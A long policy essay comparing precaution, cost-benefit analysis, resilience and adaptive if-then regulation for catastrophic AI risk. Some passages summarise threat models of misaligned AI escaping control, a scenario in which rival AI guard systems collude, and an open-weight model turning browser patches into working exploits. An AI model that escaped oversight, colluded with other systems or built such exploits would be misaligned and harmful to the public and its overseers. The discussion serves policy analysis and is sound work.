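Jon Elster similarly complained that a political scientist could be made to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. Phillips-Robins answers that biases distort rules of thumb such as precaution just as much as they distort estimates, so officials should try to make better estimates. Officials can also revise an estimate as they learn more. This answer is reasonable for AI, where officials have to decide something now, but it depends on better estimates being possible.

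### Why precaution doesn't say what to do

Phillips-Robins also objects that the precautionary principle gives too little guidance. Suppose a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Maximin requires the regulator to reject the drug, even though the expected number of people harmed is only 20 if the danger would harm 2 million.

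Gardiner's condition that a threat must be credible might allow the drug, but the required level of credibility would have to vary. A 0.01 percent chance of an accident might be acceptable at a nuclear power plant, while a 0.001 percent chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. To explain the difference, an official needs estimates of both probability and harm, which a cost-benefit analysis also requires.

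Pandemics illustrate a more practical problem with the principle of considering only the worst outcome. Vaccines, stockpiles and laboratory rules all make that outcome less likely, but none rules it out, so the principle gives no reason to prefer any of them. Phillips-Robins concludes that the principle offers little more guidance than "Do something!"

The objection is weaker against the proposal that AI developers should have to prove their systems safe, because that requirement gives them a clear instruction. But it is hard to set a sensible limit on risk without considering what a model's benefits are worth, so cost-benefit analysis could help set the standard developers have to meet.

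### Written reasons beside the numbers

Phillips-Robins does not trust the numbers on their own, partly because of fat tails. Share prices have fat tails too. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, was 50.3 percent. On a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16 percent. An analyst using that curve could describe most months well but be badly wrong about the extreme months, which matter most. Weitzman's dismal theorem describes an extreme version of the same problem.

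Another reason is the problem behind Pascal's mugging, which philosophers call fanaticism: a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh every other consideration. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that price, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of destroying the Earth, and a high enough price on extinction would have justified banning them.

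Refusing to follow such reasoning is harder than it looks. Most people would prefer a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more. If they repeat this exchange enough times, they end up with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of lives, even though they found each step reasonable.

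Phillips-Robins offers a practical solution, which is for officials to rely more on what they know about the usual results of safety programmes when a new estimate is more extreme. An estimate that a policy will save billions of lives, rather than a plausible number such as ten, suggests a mistake in the analysis. In some statistical models, a programme's expected benefit even falls as its supporters claim more for it.

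When a cost-benefit result relies heavily on a tiny chance of a vast harm, the agency should also give a plausible justification in words. For AI, it might explain how a system could cause the harm, why existing safeguards would fail and what the rule would change. Outside experts and members of Congress could then challenge the reasoning even if they had no view on the probability. This requirement would in effect stop an agency from acting on a large estimate that nobody can explain. It is less clear what an agency should do when the explanation is convincing but the estimate is small.

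### What removing a 1 percent risk is worth

Agencies compare deaths with costs by using the value of a statistical life. Economists infer it from what people pay for products such as smoke alarms, or from the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values of around $10 million or more.

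At $10 million per life, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's average output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000, but spending it would protect decades of remaining life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output. However, the calculation applies evidence about very small risks to a much larger one. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk.

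Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied the method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They considered a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expected to cost less than $400 billion. They assumed that it would reduce the total risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

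1. Since such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of the population, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

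The programme passes a cost-benefit test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so the result does not depend on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider this essential, because no democracy would keep imposing extreme costs on living people for the sake of people who might exist one day.

The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With their other cautious assumptions, the programme would stop paying for itself if the reduction were below about 0.06 points. The programme is also mostly pandemic defence, with only up to $10 billion going to AI safety and governance, so the total is little guide to whether the AI measures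 are worthwhile by themselves.

### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considered AI separately. His model assumes that AI development goes ahead and that, after ten years, there is a single moment at which AI might kill everyone. If it does not, people enjoy the rest of their lives. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing this risk, and should keep spending on safety until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

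In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Jones considers this conservative, since the median answers in a large survey of AI researchers were 5 or 10 percent. Jones also assumes that spending has diminishing returns and can remove at most half the risk, and that spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. The remaining life of an average American is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption, and future generations are given no weight.

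With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, or roughly $13,400 a year for each American. This would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
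| One year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

None of these changes alone brings spending below 5 percent of GDP, but combinations of them can. Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying most of the other assumptions widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and in 65 percent of the runs it was at least 1 percent. In 33 percent, it was best to spend nothing. These were mainly runs where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

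Optimal spending in Jones's model also changes abruptly with the risk. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, it reaches zero once the risk falls to about 0.24 percent. A government that cannot tell a risk of 0.2 percent from one of 1 percent would not know from this model whether to spend nothing or a sixth of its national income. The effectiveness of spending matters just as much and is perhaps even less well known, since nobody has measured how much of the danger a trillion dollars of safety work would remove.

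Jones compares his results with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He admits that few people think this was the ideal amount. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) tested his reasoning on asteroids, which, like AI, could kill everyone. She estimated that about $3 billion of American spending had reduced the ten-year risk to the US population by 0.0012 percentage points, saving about 4,000 lives in expectation. That is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure.

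Chevalier considers whether people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or cannot judge how much spending a very small risk deserves. She still finds Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly more in AI safety, hard to dispute. But she points out that Jones's typical person gets the full benefit of the spending, while a country that makes AI safer shares the benefit with the whole world. Other countries might leave that country to pay, or take more risks themselves.

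### A guessed probability, lost benefits and convenient zeros

Critics can fairly say that these analyses turn a guess about probability into an impressive sum of money. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further in *Dark Speculation*, arguing that analysts have not anticipated many of the harms that frontier AI might cause, so they cannot list the events that need probabilities. Jones avoids making such a list by using one figure for the total risk, but a regulator choosing between safeguards needs to know what each would prevent.

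Supporters can answer that a wide range of risk estimates is still useful if the decision is the same across the range. An inexpensive test may be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 5 percent, while a ten-year ban may depend on the exact figure. Two officials who agree on the risk but not on a rule can also use the analysis to find out whether they disagree about the rule's cost or its effectiveness.

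A second difficulty is that AI may save lives as well as endanger them. In a 2024 model, Jones found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks of extinction if AI also reduced mortality. For example, Shulman and Thornley expect about 6.5 percent of Americans to die from other causes over the next decade. If AI helped medicine reduce those deaths by a fifth, the average American's risk of dying would fall by 1.3 percentage points, which is more than a 1 percent chance of extinction would add to it. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because new cures would mostly help older people, while extinction would also kill young people, who have many more years to live. *The AI Dilemma*, which extends the 2024 model, found less reason to accept high risks if the economy could also grow without advanced AI.

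This is a strong argument against long delays and bans, because people could die waiting for treatments, but a much weaker one against spending money on safety while development continues. If AI makes life longer and richer, people have more to lose in a catastrophe. When Jones raised the value of a life from $10 million to $15 million, the best level of safety spending rose from 15.8 to 20.2 percent of GDP.

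Agencies can also round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, which Phillips-Robins says the Supreme Court has allowed in some circumstances. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that killed all 330 million Americans would have an expected toll of 33,000 deaths, or $330 billion at $10 million per death. An agency that rounded the probability to zero would count none of that. Jones's model also produces zeros, but through a calculation that others can check.

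Agencies may be tempted to leave out inconvenient benefits even when a rule doesn't concern catastrophes. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, accuses the Trump administration's agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing. Under Phillips-Robins's proposed principles, agencies should not ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off. But the principles would not be binding, so an agency determined to count such a risk as zero could still do so.

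## The case for waiting, learning and building resilience

Supporters of precaution and of cost-benefit analysis both want governments to act against a danger that nobody has yet observed. A third group would mostly hold off restricting AI developers until more evidence arrives, and would use the time to make hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack and quicker to recover. Some in this group expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt. Others make no forecast about AI but worry about what governments lose by legislating too soon.

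### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest statement of the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They think people can stay in charge of AI without drastic laws or a scientific breakthrough, and they reject the picture of it as something like a separate species that may escape human control.

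Their argument about speed separates stages that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Invention can be very fast, but with earlier technologies the later stages took decades. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

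Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and regulation, to keep AI out of consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also think most of AI's harm comes from its use rather than its development, so even rapid progress in the laboratory would leave time to react.

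Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to systems that pursue aims their makers never intended. They argue that if a robot robbed a shop because someone had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it a factory to run. They call the risk of such a catastrophe "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero and that research might settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers similarly gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Since Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

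Resilience is the main approach Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it includes a good deal of law. They call for transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, could support all of these measures. They would be less happy with others, such as promoting competition through open releases of models and spreading authority among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend them, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

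### How much time restrictions buy

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI's effect on jobs but not their account of its dangers. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued that even developers do not foresee some of the abilities that emerge in their models, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules to keep dangerous products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied by defining the term. In their view, an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these marks it has:

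- **It is precautionary.** It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm they have seen, especially when a less restrictive measure could deal with the risk.
- **It burdens people who are not directly responsible.** For example, it limits what a company may release because a criminal might misuse the product.
- **It bypasses normal government.** A president imposes it by emergency declaration or executive order, without the usual democratic checks.

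A statute requiring a licence for every new model would have the first two marks, and the same requirement imposed by a president acting alone would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release much milder, and call American export controls on chips modest. The second mark fits misuse better than loss of control, because if a system escapes its developer's supervision, there is no criminal to blame and the developer is the obvious party to restrict.

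They object on practical grounds that restricting access to powerful models, which they call nonproliferation, gains very little time. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet controlling them has still taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the basic techniques are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

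Measurements made in 2026 largely support them. In December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it attacked three new simulated networks about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had produced in June. Moonshot AI had published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic produced its model. AISI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, gave a similar figure.

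Epoch AI found that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, although the gap has been as long as 14. These averages may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers cannot prepare their models for as easily. Describing the lag as "a few months at most" is therefore a little too strong, but most of the estimates are well under a year.

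However, all these figures were gathered while companies were allowed to publish their models' weights, so they do not show how long the gap would be if governments forbade it. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments serious about a ban would also have to control paid online access to capable models, license new releases and perhaps restrict the movement of researchers. They challenge supporters of restriction to say how far they would go.

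The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", had already given a partial answer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group says it does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects the leading companies' systems to become dangerous long before open ones do, so it would regulate those companies and seek treaties between governments. That is a reasonable reply if the danger begins inside a leading company. But restrictions can only delay a terrorist who would use a downloaded model, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that a few months' warning could help defenders prepare.

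### Defending the targets

Kapoor and Narayanan take their model of resilience from the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Software makers dealt with these threats by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing repairs, rather than by restricting access to computers. They also used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but defenders gained more, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

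The proposal would extend this kind of protection to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which can do little to defend themselves. Experts would use AI to attack these systems, with permission, and report what they find.

In biology, advocates of resilience would concentrate on the steps between knowing how to make a weapon and having one. An attacker helped by AI still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to get past these checks with AI. The checks would also work against an attacker who never used AI. These measures resemble the ten-year programme that Shulman and Thornley costed, which was mostly pandemic defence, so someone who prefers to weigh costs and benefits could support them too.

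Events in October 2026 cast doubt on the claim that better tools favour defenders. Firefox's developers publish repairs to the browser's code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can use the repairs to find flaws that users' browsers still have. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 apiece. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

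The same month became known as "Black October" after a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also thought the reported strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, and expected the rise in known flaws to level off eventually. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted a rough transition, so a bad month does not refute them. But the Firefox result shows that finding flaws first is not enough if repairs arrive late. Repairs probably arrive latest at the hospitals and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about most.

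Their forecast that AI would spread slowly where safety is at stake has fared worse. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) found in December that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption was growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. This weakens the premise that people will have decades to adapt, though it makes building resilience more urgent.

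Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm. They also concede that resilience requires competent policymaking, which American governments have not managed. Legislators would have to provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and many local operators would have to act on warnings. Restricting a few companies is much simpler, and a president can attempt it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking, or they will end up with harsher measures that work less well.

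That may be true, but it compares restriction as governments would actually carry it out with resilience as they should. A government that cannot pay for hospital security this year will not have it when the next model arrives. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable a country is to the risks of advanced AI and how resilient it is, which could help officials decide where to spend first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that this spending is also in a country's own interest. Jackson expects AI accidents to recur, as they do in other complex systems, and argues that countries that handle them well could overtake the country that wins the race to build the best models.

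### Fast adopters and harms without recovery

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the wrong users, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Hospitals are slow to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Some aggressive adopters are also reckless. In 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler", and its owners took it down only briefly before restoring it.

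Narayanan and Kapoor warn that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Hours of use are a good guide to AI's effect on the economy, but they are a poor guide to its danger because a doctor may need only a minute to ask it a question on which a patient's life depends.

The adopters who matter most for catastrophic risk are the AI companies, which face few of the obstacles to adoption that a hospital does. If their systems take over AI research, AI abilities could rise steeply while the rest of the economy is still adjusting. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because systems have to learn from the real world, and safety limits how fast they can do so. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to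 drive in a few months, so the delay may only reflect how inefficiently today's systems learn.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), both sides agreed that the normal view would have failed if, within a decade, developers built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can. That has not happened. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks wrong, at least in mathematics, because AI systems proved long-open conjectures in 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The evidence from 2026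 therefore weakens the claim that AI's abilities are limited more than the claim that open-ended work holds AI back.

Resilience also assumes that societies can recover, which they can do after a cyberattack or a pandemic but not after extinction or a permanent loss of control. The AI Futures Project fears that people will get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. It adds that giving defenders more AI does not help if their systems are misaligned too. In its worst scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead.

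Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that resilience can stop a disaster from reaching that point. A misaligned system has to gain power before it can do irreversible damage, and secure infrastructure, limited access and constant monitoring all make that harder. This is a good answer for systems roughly as capable as the people watching them. In the joint statement, both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they disagreed about whether the other controls would still work once systems became far more capable than humans. If those controls failed, resilience would provide little protection.

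The AI Futures Project also objects to giving "speculative" risks less weight. In early March 2020, people who relied on past frequencies could have called a Covid-19 pandemic speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. By the time the evidence arrived, the best time to prepare had passed. The group acknowledges that other alarms proved false, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, but argues that uncertainty does not justify acting as if safety were certain.

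### Keeping the option to legislate

Will Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) bases its argument on the idea of a "real option" from finance, not on any forecast about AI. A mining company with the right to open a copper mine can wait to see what happens to the price of copper. The right is valuable even while unused, and the company gives it up once it starts digging. A regulator can likewise act now or wait until it knows more. A proposed rule should therefore bring enough benefit to make up for the flexibility the regulator loses by adopting it.

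Rinehart denies that waiting would leave AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on it, in addition to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. He concedes that waiting creates uncertainty for companies, which is one reason large ones often ask for federal rules. He mainly criticizes hurried state legislation, and thinks speculative risks should be handled at the federal level. He considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks.

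The same theory can also support early action, since Sunstein's principle for irreversible harms also rests on the value of keeping options open. Whether the theory favors waiting or acting early depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though slowly, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its developer has published the weights. Rinehart's argument is more persuasive about detailed rules for ordinary chatbots than about that kind of release.

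Waiting also does little good unless regulators learn something from it. As long as developers control most of the safety testing, a regulator who waits two years may know little more than today. If detection matters as much as Rinehart says, someone outside the companies needs a right to inspect their work, and that may require legislation. A duty to report test results and serious incidents would limit flexibility far less than a licensing system, and would make the remaining wait more useful.

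### Laws that outlast their reasons

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) go further than Rinehart. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, they argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They call statutes "sticky" because once a law is in force, companies reorganise around it, and the people who administer it or advise on compliance gain an interest in keeping it. Regulatory mistakes in a large market can also spread to other places. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard, which spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country.

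Their example from AI is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model is subject to extra duties. The drafters of California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, another bill on advanced models, used such thresholds to single out the largest systems. As developers use more computation, a fixed threshold covers many models the drafters did not have in mind, and computation may also be a poor guide to danger.

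If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier would have them include a sunset clause, with renewal depending on evidence that the law worked, and delay its start until regulators have the staff and tests to enforce it. They would also have the statute specify who must review its results, by what measures, and what findings would lead to repeal. The delayed start is useful because an agency gains little from demanding safety reports it cannot judge. But it could also let opponents block a law indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency.

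Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will write such laws, because voters reward visible action. They would rather rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Courts already judge whether a product was defective or its maker careless, and they can do the same when a chatbot makes a false accusation or a self-driving car crashes. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted.

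The threat of a lawsuit, however, does little to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Dickinson and Frazier allow for targeted, temporary statutes where "truly novel, systemic risks emerge", and a catastrophic risk from AI is an obvious candidate. Their evidence, which also includes costly environmental paperwork, gives legislators good reason to draft such a statute carefully but less reason to go without one, because the absence of a law can also be hard to change. Companies that have spent years and billions of dollars building products without a safety requirement will have reasons to resist one later.

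## The case for rules that adjust as AI changes

Dickinson and Frazier fear bad laws that nobody repeals, while supporters of precaution fear having no law when a dangerous model arrives. Both fears are strongest if rules stay as written. Supporters of adaptive regulation would write rules that are meant to change. For instance, a legislature could require only tests and reports from AI developers today, with stricter duties taking effect only if the results meet conditions set in the same law. This partly avoids the choice between acting early and acting late, although lawmakers still have to decide early what should count as a reason for change and who may act on it.

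### What sets off a change

| Device | What sets off a change | Who decides the new content |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A date | The agency or legislature |
| Sunset clause | A date, unless lawmakers renew the rule | The legislature |
| Outcome duty | A revised technical standard | Engineers, companies and officials |
| Delegated power | An agency's judgement | The agency |
| If-then rule | A test result or other stated event | Lawmakers or regulators, in advance |
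| Soft law | Agreement among its authors | Companies, professional bodies or governments |
| Licensed private regulator | A better method, or pressure from the government | The private regulator, within public goals |

Scheduled reviews and sunset clauses both depend on the calendar. If a legislature is deadlocked, a rule due for review stays in force even if it is outdated, while a rule with a sunset clause expires even if it is still useful. Shorter intervals reduce how long an outdated rule waits for review. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies review their arrangements for AI every three or six months, with triggers that can tighten controls between reviews. A ministry could do this for its own use of AI much more easily than a parliament could for a statute.

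Lawmakers can also specify only the outcome that companies must achieve and leave the details, which go out of date fastest, to technical standards. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives an example from China, where a 2023 regulation on generative AI banned broad categories of harmful content. A standards committee then specified that a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The committee can change the questions or the percentages without amending the regulation. A related approach is management-based regulation, in which each company assesses its own risks and writes a plan for managing them, which a regulator sometimes has to approve. This helps when the regulator knows less than the company, but such a regulator may also struggle to recognise a bad plan.

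Delegation goes further by letting an expert agency write and revise binding rules itself. The EU's AI Act does this in part by letting the European Commission change some details through delegated acts. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wanted standards that experts could revise quickly, and considered giving an authority the power to punish violations or license models. They also wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments if significant new information emerged after a model's release.

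Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and private standards that no court can directly enforce. Marchant defends it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), mainly because people can try it quickly and drop what fails. He recalled that some participants in discussions fifteen years earlier had insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no nanotechnology-specific law. Soft law can also be enforced indirectly. Leading journals reject stem cell research that breaks agreed standards, insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and courts may hold that company liable for the resulting damage.

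Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. He also noted that it is hard to get companies to follow guidelines that reduce their profits. Holding back a dangerous but valuable model would reduce profits. Soft law is therefore a weak last defence against catastrophe, but a good way to try out tests that a statute might later require.

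### Requirements that switch on automatically

In their 2024 paper on extreme risks, Bengio and colleagues argued that the key to governing AI under uncertainty is to have policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements apply if AI advances rapidly and relax if progress slows. Legislators can then pass the law without first agreeing on AI's future, and they don't have to pass a new one during an emergency.

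It is less obvious how such rules would relax. Developers do not forget how to build capable models, so slower progress would mostly just keep further requirements from taking effect. But existing requirements can become stricter than necessary. Bengio and colleagues want large safety margins for now, but they expect better tests to allow smaller ones. Better defences elsewhere, such as the screening of DNA orders, could have the same effect. American rules on recombinant DNA began strict in the 1970s and loosened with experience, which a law that could only tighten would not allow.

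Automatic rules still need people to run them. Bengio and colleagues called for well-funded institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, and for outside auditors with access to models from the start of development. Until government regulations were complete, they wanted companies to publish detailed if-then commitments and independent experts to examine them.

### One rule, from test to safeguard

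Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these commitments in 2023, later worked through an example that a company or a regulator could use. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His example concerns chemical and biological weapons:

1. The regulator defines a "tripwire", the capability that triggers the rule. Here a model reaches it by advising an attacker so well that he has a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
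2. Testers look for the capability. Ideally they would give the model to one group of novices, give another group only ordinary sources such as textbooks, and compare the results. Since nobody can do this with real weapons, they set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, more often, ask the model questions. A model that does badly on basic biology is unlikely to replace an expert adviser.
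3. The regulator leaves a buffer. The rule takes effect when the results suggest that the tripwire is near, before anyone has shown that the model has crossed it.
4. The developer puts two safeguards in place. Determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, which a team of testers checks by trying to get it. Terrorists must also be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights.
5. If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it may not release the model or even store it. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

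Karnofsky thought that even people who think the capability will never arrive could accept such a rule, since they would expect it to require little more than the testing.

Each stage can fail. Testers may miss the capability, for instance by prompting the model badly or giving it too few tools. Suppose a test detects the capability in 90 percent of the models that have it. If developers produce five such models and the errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that the test will miss at least one. A wider buffer lowers that figure but places expensive restrictions on more models that are harmless.

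The threshold may also be too high. A model that gives an attacker a 5 percent chance of success would not trigger a rule set at 10 percent. But if twenty people each tried with those odds, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 percent. A sensible threshold therefore depends partly on how many people are likely to try, which regulators cannot learn by testing the model.

A warning must come early enough for the developer to build the safeguard. If better security takes twelve months to build and the developer's models go from the first warning to the tripwire in eight, the developer must either pause development for four months or break the rule. Developers are most tempted to break it when competitors carry on. Karnofsky suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for that situation. Such a clause would be less necessary in a law that covered every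 developer in a country, although foreign developers might still be exempt.

Some of these problems have already appeared in practice. Anthropic (2026), reviewing its own if-then policy, found its capability levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished them. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which suggests that an if-then rule can work without a definite answer if the company treats doubt as a reason for caution. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now believes the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake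 and prefers aspirational goals.

A law could settle in advance what happens when the results are ambiguous, but legislators would have to decide whether developers or regulators should carry the burden of proof. Under if-then rules, that dispute about precaution remains, but only for models near the threshold, where there is at least some evidence to argue about.

An if-then rule also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to list. Karnofsky replies that some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights, would help against many unlisted dangers. He accepts that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

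### How late the air quality reviews ran

American agencies were experimenting with adaptive rules long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) used "planned adaptation" to describe programmes that combined a prior commitment to reconsider a rule from scratch with an organised effort to gather new evidence for doing so. Of the 32 federal initiatives they examined, only five qualified, covering air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition. Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them. The road safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but the staff interviewed knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust those rules.

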